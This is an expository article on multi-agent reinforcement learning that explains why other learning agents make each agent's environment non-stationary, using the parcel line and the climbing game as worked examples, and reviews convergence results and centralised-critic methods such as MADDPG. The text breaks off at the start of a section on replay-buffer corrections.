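# Non-stationarity and scale in multi-agent reinforcement learning with sparse, delayed rewards

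## Background: many learners, one environment, one late reward

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes its surroundings, chooses actions and adjusts its choices in response to a numerical reward. Agents can be traffic signals at neighbouring junctions, routers that forward packets, robots in a fleet or players in a team game. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023) lists all of these areas among the field's applications. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) has a section on a more recent application, teams of language-model agents.

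Most reinforcement learning theory concerns a single learner. When several agents learn at once, each agent's problem changes as the others learn, the number of possible joint actions multiplies, and a single reward at the end of a long task makes it hard to tell which agents earned it. These problems remain open. In *Scaling up multi-agent reinforcement learning for large agent teams and long-horizon tasks*, Geng, Pateria and colleagues (2026) name the number of agents and the length of the task as critical considerations for applying these methods to complex problems.

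### One agent

The usual model of a single learner is the Markov decision process. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition law $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability of each next state $s'$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent observes the state, picks an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to its next state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent's *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$.

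An agent that always grabbed the largest immediate reward would do badly at anything that takes preparation. The goal is therefore the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with the later ones shrunk:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the current return. A task that ends after a fixed number of steps does not need discounting, so $\gamma$ can be set to 1.

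The *Q-function* attaches an expected return to each choice:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\right]$$

The Q-function gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. $Q^*$ denotes the Q-function of the best policy. An agent that knows $Q^*$ can act optimally without planning ahead, by choosing the action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state.

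The agent does not know $P$ or $R$, so it has to learn from experience. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with one estimate for every pair of state and action, and corrects one entry after each step:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b), \qquad Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(y - Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)\bigr)$$

Here $y$ is a newer estimate than the one in the table, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action $b$ in the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ is the fraction of the gap between the two estimates that the update closes. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 5, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. Then $y = 1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$, and the entry moves a tenth of the way there, from 2 to 2.35. Most of this $y$ comes from another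 entry in the same table, which is itself an estimate.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is now a function with parameters $\theta$, usually a neural network, and $J(\theta)$ is its expected return. The gradient of $J$, the direction in parameter space in which the return climbs fastest, works out as

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\,Q_{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\right]$$

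The term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ points towards parameters that make action $a$ more likely in state $s$. The Q-value weights this term, so an action that leads to a high return gets a stronger push than one that leads to a low return. The true Q-value is unknown during learning, so REINFORCE, one of the simplest of these methods, uses the return the agent collected instead. These returns are noisy. Subtracting a baseline, typically an estimate of the average return from that state, reduces the noise without changing the gradient on average. Actor-critic methods train a *critic*, a learned value estimate that replaces the return, so the policy can improve before the episode ends.

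The convergence proofs for Q-learning and policy gradients assume one environment that does not change. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates reach $Q^*$ with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, a table stores the estimates, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. Their proof treats each past step as a card that records the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The deck of cards defines an artificial decision process whose optimal Q-values are exactly the current estimates. As the deck grows, this process approaches the real one, because every card is an unbiased sample of the same transition law and the same average rewards. If that law changed during learning, the artificial process would have no single real process to approach.

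In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (1999), Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved that policy gradient methods converge when the policy is represented by any differentiable function, including a neural network, but only to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change improves. Their proof also assumes a single decision process with fixed rules. Littman had already pointed out in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) that the theory of such processes assumes a stationary environment, which excludes a second agent that adapts.

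### Many agents

Littman's remedy was the *Markov game*. Each of $N$ agents has its own set of actions, and the next state and the rewards now depend on the *joint action*, the actions of all agents at that step:

$$P(s' \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^N), \qquad R^i(s, a^1, \dots, a^N)$$

Each agent $i$ has its own policy $\pi^i$, and together these make up the joint policy. Lloyd Shapley defined the model in 1953, before researchers used it in machine learning, and called it a stochastic game (Solan and Vieille, 2015, *Stochastic games*).

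*Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research*, a blog post from the UoE Agents research group, points out that "maximise the expected return" fully specifies the goal in a Markov decision process but not in a Markov game. In a Markov game, one agent's return depends on what the others do, so its policy cannot be evaluated without knowing theirs. The goal therefore has to cover the whole joint policy. The usual choice is a *Nash equilibrium*, a joint policy from which no agent can raise its own expected return by changing only its own policy.

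The reward structure determines the type of game. If the rewards always sum to zero, the agents are opponents, as in the two-player grid soccer on which Littman tested his algorithm. If each agent simply has its own reward, their interests may coincide at one moment and clash at the next. A *team reward*, $R^1 = \dots = R^N$, makes the agents partners. Every agent then has the same Q-function over joint actions, and Zhang and colleagues observe that ordinary Q-learning applies if all the agents act as one decision-maker. Designers often choose a team reward because, as Huh and Mohapatra point out, a proper reward for each individual can be hard to write down when one for the group is trivial. In soccer, for example, one defender's step to the left is much harder to score than the whole match. A team reward leaves the problem of *credit assignment*, which is working out how much each agent,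 or each step, contributed.

In a Markov game every agent sees the whole state. Few real agents do. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of two robots that push a box together: talking takes time that they could spend pushing, so between messages each has only its own sensors to go on. Their model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has a team reward, and it adds a set of possible observations for each agent and a table

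$$O(o^1, \dots, o^N \mid a^1, \dots, a^N, s')$$

with the probability that the agents receive observations $o^1, \dots, o^N$ after their joint action has led to state $s'$. One observation may not reveal the state, so each agent's policy maps its whole history of observations to an action. Amato warns that policies which react to the latest observation alone can be arbitrarily worse.

Private information makes planning much harder. Computing the best policy for an ordinary Markov decision process takes time polynomial in the size of the problem. Bernstein and colleagues proved that solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even with only two agents. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, and solving the problem probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Practical methods therefore look for good joint policies without guaranteeing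 that they are optimal.

### Three ways to train a team

A Dec-POMDP restricts what the agents know when they act. It leaves open what the learning algorithm may know while it trains them.

At one extreme, both training and execution are centralized. One controller collects every agent's observations and chooses the joint action, so the team becomes a single agent with a very large action set. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, controlled all its units this way. This approach needs fast, unlimited and error-free communication for as long as the team operates, and the joint action and observation sets grow exponentially with the number of agents.

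At the other extreme, each agent is an *independent learner* that runs any single-agent algorithm on its own observations, its own actions and the reward, and treats all other agents as part of its environment. This is also the only option when the agents must learn while deployed, with no training phase beforehand. However, because the other agents are learning too, each agent's environment is no longer fixed, as the single-agent convergence proofs assume. For independent Q-learning, Amato calls it an open question which assumptions would restore convergence. Independent policy-gradient learners with a team reward still reach a local optimum under mild assumptions, provided that they all run the same algorithm and update at the same time on the same data.

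Most current work takes a middle course, *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use all agents' observations, actions and policies, and even the true state. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own history alone. The term is loose, and Amato knows of no formal definition. Amato interprets it to cover any use of information or coordination during learning that the agents will lack when they act. This includes *parameter sharing*, in which one network trains on the experience of several agents and all of them act with it.

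### The parcel line

A toy problem combines all the difficulties. $N$ robots stand in a row, and robot 1 starts with a parcel. At every step each robot chooses "pass" or "keep", but only the holder's choice matters. If robot $i < N$ holds the parcel and passes, robot $i+1$ has it at the next step. If robot $N$ holds it and passes, the parcel leaves the line. The team earns 1 if the parcel leaves the line by step $N$, and otherwise 0. Since the parcel needs $N$ passes in $N$ steps, each robot $i$ must pass at step $i$, and a single "keep" by a holder loses the reward.

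The state is the parcel's position and the step count. If every robot sees the whole line, this is a Markov game with a team reward. If each robot sees only whether it holds the parcel, it is a Dec-POMDP, though a mild one, because the robots' combined observations would reveal the parcel's position.

The best joint policy is for every robot to always pass. With two or more robots, the policy in which every robot always keeps is also a Nash equilibrium when judged from the start of an episode, because a robot that switches to passing while the rest still keep gains nothing. A team can therefore be stuck at a return of 0 with no robot able to improve it alone. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter definition, which must hold at every state, and it excludes this case because robot $N$ would gain by passing if the parcel ever reached it in time.

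The partners change under each learner. If robot $j$ passes with probability $p_j$ when it holds the parcel, then for robot 1 at the first step

$$Q(\text{pass}) = \gamma^{N-1}\, p_2\, p_3 \cdots p_N, \qquad Q(\text{keep}) = 0,$$

so the value of robot 1's correct action moves whenever any other robot's policy moves. There are $2^N$ joint actions at each step, 1,024 for ten robots and more than a million for twenty, although only one robot's choice ever counts. The reward is late and shared: nothing arrives before step $N$, every robot then receives the same 1 or 0, and a 0 looks the same whichever robot kept the parcel. Ten robots that start out choosing at random will see the 1 about once in 1,024 episodes.

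## Why the environment shifts under an independent learner

To an independent learner, the other agents are part of the environment. Let $a^{-i}$ stand for the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and $\pi^{-i}(a^{-i} \mid s)$ for the probability that the others choose those actions in state $s$, which is the product of their individual policies. The transition and reward probabilities that agent $i$ experiences are then averages over the others' behaviour:

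$$P^i(s' \mid s, a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} \pi^{-i}(a^{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a^i, a^{-i}), \qquad R^i(s, a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} \pi^{-i}(a^{-i} \mid s)\, R^i(s, a^i, a^{-i})$$

The rules of the game, $P(s' \mid s, a^i, a^{-i})$ and $R^i(s, a^i, a^{-i})$, never change, but the weights in the averages do. Suppose any of the other agents updates its policy between training steps $k$ and $k+1$. Agent $i$'s transition probabilities then move by

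$$P^i_{k+1}(s' \mid s, a^i) - P^i_k(s' \mid s, a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} \bigl[\pi^{-i}_{k+1}(a^{-i} \mid s) - \pi^{-i}_k(a^{-i} \mid s)\bigr]\, P(s' \mid s, a^i, a^{-i})$$

This difference is zero only if the update doesn't change the other agents' behaviour in state $s$, their actions there don't affect the next state, or the changes cancel out. The rewards shift in the same way.

If the other agents stop learning, their action probabilities stay fixed. The transition and reward functions, averaged over those agents' actions, then define an ordinary Markov decision process, and Q-learning converges to the best reply to those particular partners. Some training schemes freeze all agents but one for this reason. If the others keep learning, early and late steps are sampled from different transition distributions, so Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof no longer applies.

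*Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines for each agent a Q-function over its own actions only, with the other agents' actions averaged out. The recursive equation for this function (immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state) contains the other agents' policies, so each time another agent updates its policy, the solution that Q-learning is moving toward also changes.

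The parcel line shows how large the shift can be. With three robots and no discounting, passing at the first step is worth 0.25 to robot 1 if each of the other two passes half the time. If both improve to 0.9, it is worth 0.81, although robot 1 has done nothing differently. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make the same point about whole policies in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. An agent's expected return can change from one update to the next even if its own policy stays fixed.

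### Drift is not noise

Q-learning copes well with random rewards and transitions because a small learning rate averages them out, which helps as long as the mean doesn't change. Suppose two robots work on a parcel line, and robot 1 has passed the parcel to robot 2 in 1,000 episodes. Robot 2 passed it on, earning a reward of 1, in 10% of the first 900 episodes and 90% of the last 100. The average reward over all 1,000 episodes is 0.18, but passing is now worth 0.9. More early episodes would only have given a more precise estimate of the old value, 0.1.

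Unlike random noise, the drift also responds to the learner. Robot 2 learns only from episodes in which it receives the parcel. If robot 1 concludes early that passing yields little reward and mostly keeps the parcel, robot 2 gets little practice, and its poor play, which discouraged robot 1, persists. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, point out that this feedback breaks the Markov property as well as stationarity. The other agents' choices depend on the history of play, so when agent $i$ returns to a state, its transition probabilities there depend on what happened on earlier visits.

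According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017), basic learners that ignore other agents treat this kind of change as random fluctuation. The survey ranks the alternatives by sophistication. An agent can forget old experience, prepare for a particular class of opponents, learn a model of the opponents it meets, or reason about what those opponents think of it.

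### The climbing game

Independent learners can do badly even in a game with one state, one step and fully shared interests. The standard example is the climbing game, from Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. Two agents each choose action $a$, $b$ or $c$ at the same time, without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the payoff in the corresponding cell:

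| | Agent 2: $a$ | Agent 2: $b$ | Agent 2: $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: $a$** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: $b$** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: $c$** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is $(a, a)$, worth 11. Early in learning, though, each agent explores more or less at random, so each action earns roughly its average against a uniformly random partner. For agent 1 these averages are

$$Q(a) = \frac{11 - 30 + 0}{3} \approx -6.33, \qquad Q(b) = \frac{-30 + 7 + 6}{3} \approx -5.67, \qquad Q(c) = \frac{0 + 0 + 5}{3} \approx 1.67$$

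For agent 2, who reads down the columns, they are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Action $c$ looks best to both, and the action that belongs to the best outcome looks terrible. From there each agent improves its own choice while the other stays put:

1. Both agents play $c$ and earn 5.
2. Against a partner who plays $c$, agent 1 can get 0, 6 or 5. It switches to $b$, and the team earns 6.
3. Against a partner who plays $b$, agent 2 can get −30, 7 or 6. It switches to $b$, and the team earns 7.
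4. At $(b, b)$, a switch to $a$ would cost either agent 37 points, and a switch to $c$ would also lose reward. Neither moves.

The team has settled at 7 when 11 was available. Claus and Boutilier's simulated agents took about 2,500 rounds to follow this path, because even the small improvements need a partner who has nearly stopped exploring. Suppose agent 2 plays $c$ except in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of rounds, which it splits evenly between $a$ and $b$. Then agent 1's expected reward is $6 - 17.5\varepsilon$ for $b$ and $5 - 5\varepsilon$ for $c$, so it prefers $b$ only once $\varepsilon$ has dropped below 8%. By the same arithmetic, agent 2 gains by moving from $c$ to $b$ only if agent 1 explores less than about 5% of the time. Getting from 7 to 11 is far harder. If agent 2 mixes $a$ and $b$, action $a$ becomes agent 1's best choice only when agent 2 plays it more than 73% of the time,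 and agent 2 has no reason to do that while agent 1 plays $b$.

Relative overgeneralisation is a failure in which agents come to prefer an action that does tolerably with many partner actions over one that does very well with a single matching action. It happens because each agent scores an action by its average result over whatever the partner does. A low score for an action $a$ therefore usually reflects poorly matched partner actions.

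Knowing the payoffs does not solve this problem. Claus and Boutilier also tested *joint-action learners*, which observe the partner's action and estimate a separate value for every cell of the payoff table. To choose an action, these agents averaged the values for each of their own actions, weighted by how often the partner had played each of its actions. The resulting averages are roughly the same as those of independent learners, and in the experiments joint-action learners did little better.

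Claus and Boutilier proved that both kinds of learner end up playing an equilibrium with probability approaching 1 if the learning rates fall in the usual way, every agent keeps trying every action, and exploration decays to zero. That equilibrium can be $(b, b)$ as well as $(a, a)$. They also doubted the theorem's practical value in complicated games, because each switch between equilibria takes longer than the last as exploration decays.

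### How Tan and Matignon read the failures

Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents*, had already found that independent Q-learners struggled in a grid world where hunters chase randomly moving prey. In the joint version of the task, two hunters must be in the prey's cell or next to it to capture it. Each independent hunter learned to walk straight at a prey. With two prey on the grid, the hunters succeeded when they happened to pick the same one and were penalized otherwise, and their performance kept fluctuating during training.

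Tan attributed the independent hunters' weaker performance to missing information, since a hunter that sensed only the prey could not tell whether its partner was close or far away. When Tan added the partner's relative position to each hunter's observation, learning started more slowly because there were many more situations to learn about, but the hunters soon overtook the independent ones. They also did better when there was only one prey and they did not have to choose which to chase. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about non-stationarity than its place in the literature might suggest, because the better pair did well even though both hunters were still learning at once.

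Matignon and colleagues separated the possible causes of such failures in games with a team reward. They list five:

- *Pareto-selection*: there are several equally good joint actions, and the agents pick parts of different ones.
- *Non-stationarity*: the others' policies change during learning.
- *Stochasticity*: the game itself has random rewards or transitions, which an agent cannot distinguish from changes in its partners' behaviour.
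- *Alter-exploration*: one agent's exploratory actions disturb what the others learn.
- *Shadowed equilibria*: a good equilibrium carries heavy penalties for a mismatch, and a safer joint action draws the agents away from it.

The last of these covers the climbing game. If one agent deviates unilaterally from $(a, a)$ or $(b, b)$, the reward can drop to −30, whereas the lowest reward after a unilateral deviation from $(c, c)$ is 0, so $(c, c)$ shadows both equilibria.

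Their experiments suggest that penalties for mismatched actions cause much of the failure to coordinate. Plain independent Q-learning found the best joint action in 16% of 500 trials of the climbing game. In a small game with several states, where the agents choose between a safe reward and a better one that needs matching actions, it found the better one in every trial when mismatches carried no penalty, but in only 6% of trials when the penalty was 100. The agents learned at the same time in both versions, so concurrent learning alone cannot explain the difference.

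The exploration schedule also matters a great deal. Matignon and colleagues used a matrix game with a penalty of 100 and reduced the randomness of the agents' choices by a constant factor after each round. The success rate was 0% with the fastest decay and about 97% with the best one, but fell to 73% when they slowed the decay slightly further. They found the good settings by trial and error.

They also tested an optimistic learner, which only ever raises its estimate of an action's value, in effect treating every bad result as a partner's mistake. It solved the ordinary climbing game in all trials. In a variant where $(b, b)$ pays 14 or 0 with equal probability, still 7 on average, it succeeded in only 7% of trials, because it valued $b$ at 14 and preferred it to the action that can pay 11. An independent learner sees only one reward per round, so it can't tell whether its partner or the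 game caused that result.

### Old data and other agents' experiments

Deep Q-learning adds another difficulty because it usually trains on random batches from a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps, so that successive updates do not all come from the same stretch of experience. This is sound for a single agent, since a transition recorded long ago under a worse policy is still a correct sample of how the environment behaves. When an independent learner trains among other learners, the buffer holds its own action, the reward and the next state, but the reward depended on partners whose policies have since changed. Lin and colleagues describe this problem as policy drift, meaning that no stable joint policy generated the data.

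In the climbing game, suppose agent 2 starts out random and then switches to always playing $a$, and agent 1 tries its three actions equally often in both periods. Against the current partner, $a$ is worth 11 and $c$ is worth 0. If a fraction $w$ of the buffer dates from the random period, averaging over the buffer gives $a$ a value of $11 - 17.33w$ and $c$ a value of $1.67w$. Agent 1 therefore still prefers $c$ if more than about 58% of the buffer is old. Discarding the old records would correct this, but agent 1 would lose the stability that the buffer provides. Less wasteful remedies exist, such as marking each record with its age.

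Exploration causes trouble even after the agents have learned good policies. If each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\varepsilon$ at a given step, the probability that at least one of them does so is

$$\psi = 1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

Matignon and colleagues call the probability that at least one agent explores the global exploration. If each agent explores 5% of the time, it is just under 10% for two agents and 40% for ten. If ten robots on the parcel line have all learned to pass, but each still chooses "keep" in 5% of its turns, the team loses the reward in 40% of episodes. For any one robot, most of those failures follow its own correct pass. If the robot treats them as evidence against passing and changes its policy, its partners face that change on top of the exploration noise.

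In their multi-state experiments, Matignon and colleagues held $\psi$ at about 10%. This keeps the noise down, but ten agents can then explore only about 1% of the time each, which is a problem when the reward is rare and the team has not yet found it.

In a penalty game extended to more players, independent Q-learning became much less reliable with larger teams when the reward for the second-best outcome was random. It found the best joint action in 100% of trials with two agents, 98% with three, 6% with four and 10% with five, even though the larger teams trained for longer. With fixed rewards, it succeeded in every trial at all four team sizes, but only with a carefully chosen exploration schedule.

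### One router, then two

Tayeen, Biswal and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents*, tried to isolate the effect in a simulated computer network of 11 routers and 18 links. One consumer requested data from one producer at a fixed rate. Each learning router used a small Q-network to choose between two outgoing links. Its reward was the negative of the average round-trip time, minus a penalty for each packet it had to resend.

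In the first run, only router N3 learned, choosing between N6 and N9, while all other routers already used the best next hop. In the second run, N9 learned as well, choosing between N8 and N4. With two learners, N3's total reward per episode was lower and fluctuated more.

The averaging equations predict this, but the two runs differ in two ways. In the first, N9 forwarded packets well and its policy never changed. In the second, its policy was changing and, at least early on, worse. A bad but fixed N9 would also have lowered N3's reward. A third run with N9 fixed on a mediocre policy would have separated the effect of a changing policy from that of a worse one. The fluctuations are better evidence of a moving environment than the lower reward is.

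The same team trained N3 with and without a replay buffer. With the buffer, rewards oscillated less but did not rise over training, and the agents reacted more slowly to sudden changes in the network. Stale data would produce this pattern, but the experiment does not show that it was the cause. In the main test, with four learning routers, a rule that takes the link with the shortest delay delivered 10% to 36% more throughput than N3.

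Zhang and colleagues note that independent learners often perform satisfactorily in practice despite lacking a convergence guarantee. *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Atif, Haji and colleagues, 2026) compared independent with centralised Q-learning in a predator-prey grid world where agents had limited speed and stamina. Centralised learning had no consistent advantage and often performed worse. Both methods used tables, so neural-network approximation cannot explain the result. The failure of a convergence proof is a reason to check independent learning for problems, but it does not by itself show that they will occur.

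### Where independent learning provably converges

For one class of games, theory guarantees that independent learners settle. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define a *Markov potential game* as one that has a single function $\Phi$ of the joint policy which tracks every agent's incentives. Write $V^i_s$ for agent $i$'s expected return from state $s$. For every agent $i$, every state $s$, any two policies $\pi^i$ and $\hat\pi^i$ for that agent, and any policies of the others,

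$$\Phi_s(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) - \Phi_s(\hat\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) = V^i_s(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) - V^i_s(\hat\pi^i, \pi^{-i})$$

In a potential game, whenever one agent alone changes its policy, its return and a single potential function shared by all agents change by the same amount. Every game with a team reward is a potential game, with the team's return as the potential. Games in which agents have different rewards can also be potential games.

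The theorem concerns agents that all see the state and simultaneously follow the gradients of their own returns, without exchanging information. Within a number of updates proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, their joint policy is an $\varepsilon$-Nash policy at least once, meaning that no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own policy. If the agents estimate their gradients from sampled episodes, the number of updates grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$.

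The proof replaces the changing environment with a single fixed objective, $\Phi$. By the definition above, the gradient of agent $i$'s return with respect to its own policy equals the gradient of $\Phi$ with respect to that policy. The agents' separate updates therefore amount to one gradient step on $\Phi$. If the step is small enough, the value of $\Phi$ increases. Since $\Phi$ is bounded, it cannot increase forever, and where it flattens out, no agent can improve much by changing only its own policy.

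"Small enough" depends on the number of agents. The step size in the theorem is

$$\eta = \frac{(1-\gamma)^3}{2 n \gamma A_{\max}}$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $A_{\max}$ the largest number of actions any of them has. Twice as many agents means steps half as long, since each agent's gradient is accurate only for as long as the others have not moved far. With ten agents, five actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, the step is about 0.00001.

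Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022) strengthened the result in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*. They removed the explicit dependence on the number of states when gradients are exact, and reduced the sample requirement to order $1/\varepsilon^5$ with function approximation. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) covers a variant that scales each step by its effect on the policy's action probabilities. This variant converged much faster than the ordinary gradient in the paper's experiments.

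These results don't guarantee that agents will find the best joint action in the climbing game. Leonardos and colleagues state that the agents may reach any point where $\Phi$ flattens out, which need not be its maximum. The climbing game has a team reward, so it is a potential game, and $(b, b)$ is a Nash equilibrium. The theorem therefore allows the agents to converge to $(b, b)$, whose payoff of 7 is below the game's maximum.

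The guarantee is also weak when the reward is rare. Ten robots on the parcel line that choose at random deliver the parcel with probability 1/1,024. If one robot switches to always passing while the others stay random, the probability doubles to 1/512, a gain of 1/1,024. Measured from the start of an episode, the untrained team is therefore already an $\varepsilon$-Nash policy for any $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 or more. The theorem guarantees improvement only for a smaller $\varepsilon$, where the number of updates, which grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, is already in the millions before counting the other factors in the bound.

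### Where it does not

A game can have a potential in each state taken alone and still have none overall. In an example from Leonardos and colleagues, agent A receives 2 whenever the game is in state 0, and agent B receives 2 whenever it is in state 1. Their actions don't affect the immediate reward, but the game stays in its current state if they choose the same action and switches if they choose different ones. In state 0, A therefore wants to match B, and B wants to differ from A. Whatever pair of actions they choose there, one of them wants to change, so if they take turns switching to their best reply, they never settle.

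Opponents that change arbitrarily are even harder to learn against. The usual measure is *regret*, the gap between the reward a learner collected over $K$ episodes and the reward the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, would have collected. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) gives a small game in which regret is unavoidable. It has one state, two actions per player, and $H$ steps per episode. The learner earns 1 if its last action matches the opponent's, and 0 otherwise. Before each episode, the opponent draws its sequence of $H$ actions at random.

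No learner can predict a coin toss, so it earns 1/2 per episode on average. With $H = 21$, the opponent's first 20 actions form one of about a million possible sequences, so over 1,000 episodes it is unlikely that more than one or two pairs of these openings match. A policy chosen in hindsight, which maps each opening to the last action that followed it, would therefore win nearly every episode. The learner earns about 500 less than this policy, and the gap grows in proportion to the number of episodes until there are roughly as many episodes as sequences. In general, the regret over $K$ episodes is at least of order $\min\{K, 2^H\}$, which is exponential in the length of the episode. This holds even if the opponent reveals its full policy after each episode.

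The learner in this game arguably does nothing wrong, since no one could have predicted the tosses, and the standard it is judged by may be unreasonable. But that standard affects which algorithms theorists can build. In one-shot games, agents can learn an equilibrium if each runs an algorithm whose average regret goes to zero against any opponent. Wang and colleagues cite the lower bound as the reason this result does not extend to Markov games.

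The two results differ in how the other agents change. In a potential game, every agent's improvement raises the same function, and small steps keep each agent's gradient nearly correct while the others change. The opponent in the lower bound replaces its whole policy between episodes and shares no objective with the learner, so one episode gives the learner no information about the next. The results also use different standards of success. An $\varepsilon$-Nash policy is a modest goal that can leave the team at 7 out of 11, whereas the regret bound compares the learner with every policy that can depend on the full history, a set whose size is doubly exponential in $H$. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* also proves that regret can grow more slowly than the number of episodes if either the set of comparison policies or the opponent's set of policies is small enough.

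Many games of interest have neither a potential nor an opponent that behaves arbitrarily. Two-player zero-sum games are one example. Ding and colleagues identify independent policy-gradient algorithms that converge in both zero-sum and fully cooperative Markov games, without the players knowing which kind they are in. For games with arbitrary rewards, the natural-gradient paper in 2021 described a large open problem: whether independent learners reach even a *correlated equilibrium*, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium and lets the agents' random choices depend on a shared signal. The V-learning algorithm has since reached equilibria of this weaker kind from a polynomial number of samples when the states and actions are few enough to list in a table.

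## Methods that steady the learning problem, and how much they help

The learning problem changes for an independent learner because its transition and reward probabilities average over its partners' changing policies. The partners have to change for the team to improve, so the usual methods instead hold constant the inputs of the value estimate, the meaning of a stored record, every policy except the one being updated, or the number of distinct policies in the team.

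### Critics that take in every agent's action

The drift enters through the average over the other agents' actions. A critic that receives those actions as inputs has no average to compute. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, built an algorithm called MADDPG on this idea. Their argument takes one line:

$$P(s' \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^N, \pi^1, \dots, \pi^N) = P(s' \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^N) = P(s' \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^N, \hat\pi^1, \dots, \hat\pi^N)$$

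Here $\hat\pi^1, \dots, \hat\pi^N$ are any other policies. Given all the actions, the policies that chose them add no information about the next state or the rewards. A transition from early in training therefore stays a correct sample, so the agents can keep a replay buffer.

Each agent $i$ has an actor $\mu^i$, which turns its own observation into a continuous action, and a critic $Q^i(x, a^1, \dots, a^N)$, where $x$ contains at least the observations of all agents. Training repeats three steps:

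1. The agents act, and the buffer stores everyone's observations, actions and rewards.
2. Each critic moves towards the target $y^i = r^i + \gamma\,\bar Q^i(x', \bar\mu^1(o'^1), \dots, \bar\mu^N(o'^N))$, where the bars mark copies of the networks that lag a little behind the current ones.
3. Each actor shifts its action in the direction that raises its own critic's estimate, while the other agents' actions stay as recorded.

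After training, the agents drop the critics, and each actor runs on its own observation. Each agent has its own critic, so the agents can have different or even opposed rewards.

The target in step 2 depends on every agent's current policy, so the value the critic must learn still changes as the agents learn. On the parcel line, the value of robot 1's first pass is $\gamma^{N-1} p_2 \cdots p_N$ even for a critic that knows all the actions at that step, because the outcome depends on later passes. The climbing game ends after one step, so the critic there learns a fixed payoff table. The actors must still choose without seeing each other's actions, as Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners did, and a correct table was not enough for those learners to succeed. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*,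 compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks, one of which was the climbing game repeated 25 times per episode. Always playing the best joint action would have earned 275 per episode. MADDPG averaged 170, slightly less than the 175 earned by always playing $(b, b)$.

The input to a critic of this kind also grows with the team. If each agent contributes 20 observation values and 5 action values, one critic takes 250 inputs for ten agents and 2,500 for a hundred, and MADDPG trains one critic per agent. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tried a critic whose input was all the agents' observations joined end to end. It did badly in StarCraft battles, particularly those with many units, while a critic given the game's own summary of the state plus one agent's observation did well.

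In the comparison by Papoudakis and colleagues, MADDPG did worse than seven of the other eight algorithms on most tasks. They attribute this to the approximation that adapts it to discrete actions. Amato notes that few people use MADDPG now, although its centralised critic is widely used.

### Old records, reweighted or dated

An independent Q-learner has no record of its partners' actions to feed to a critic, and its replay buffer mixes experience with partners from every stage of training. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) keeps the buffer and tries to correct for the age of the experience in it.

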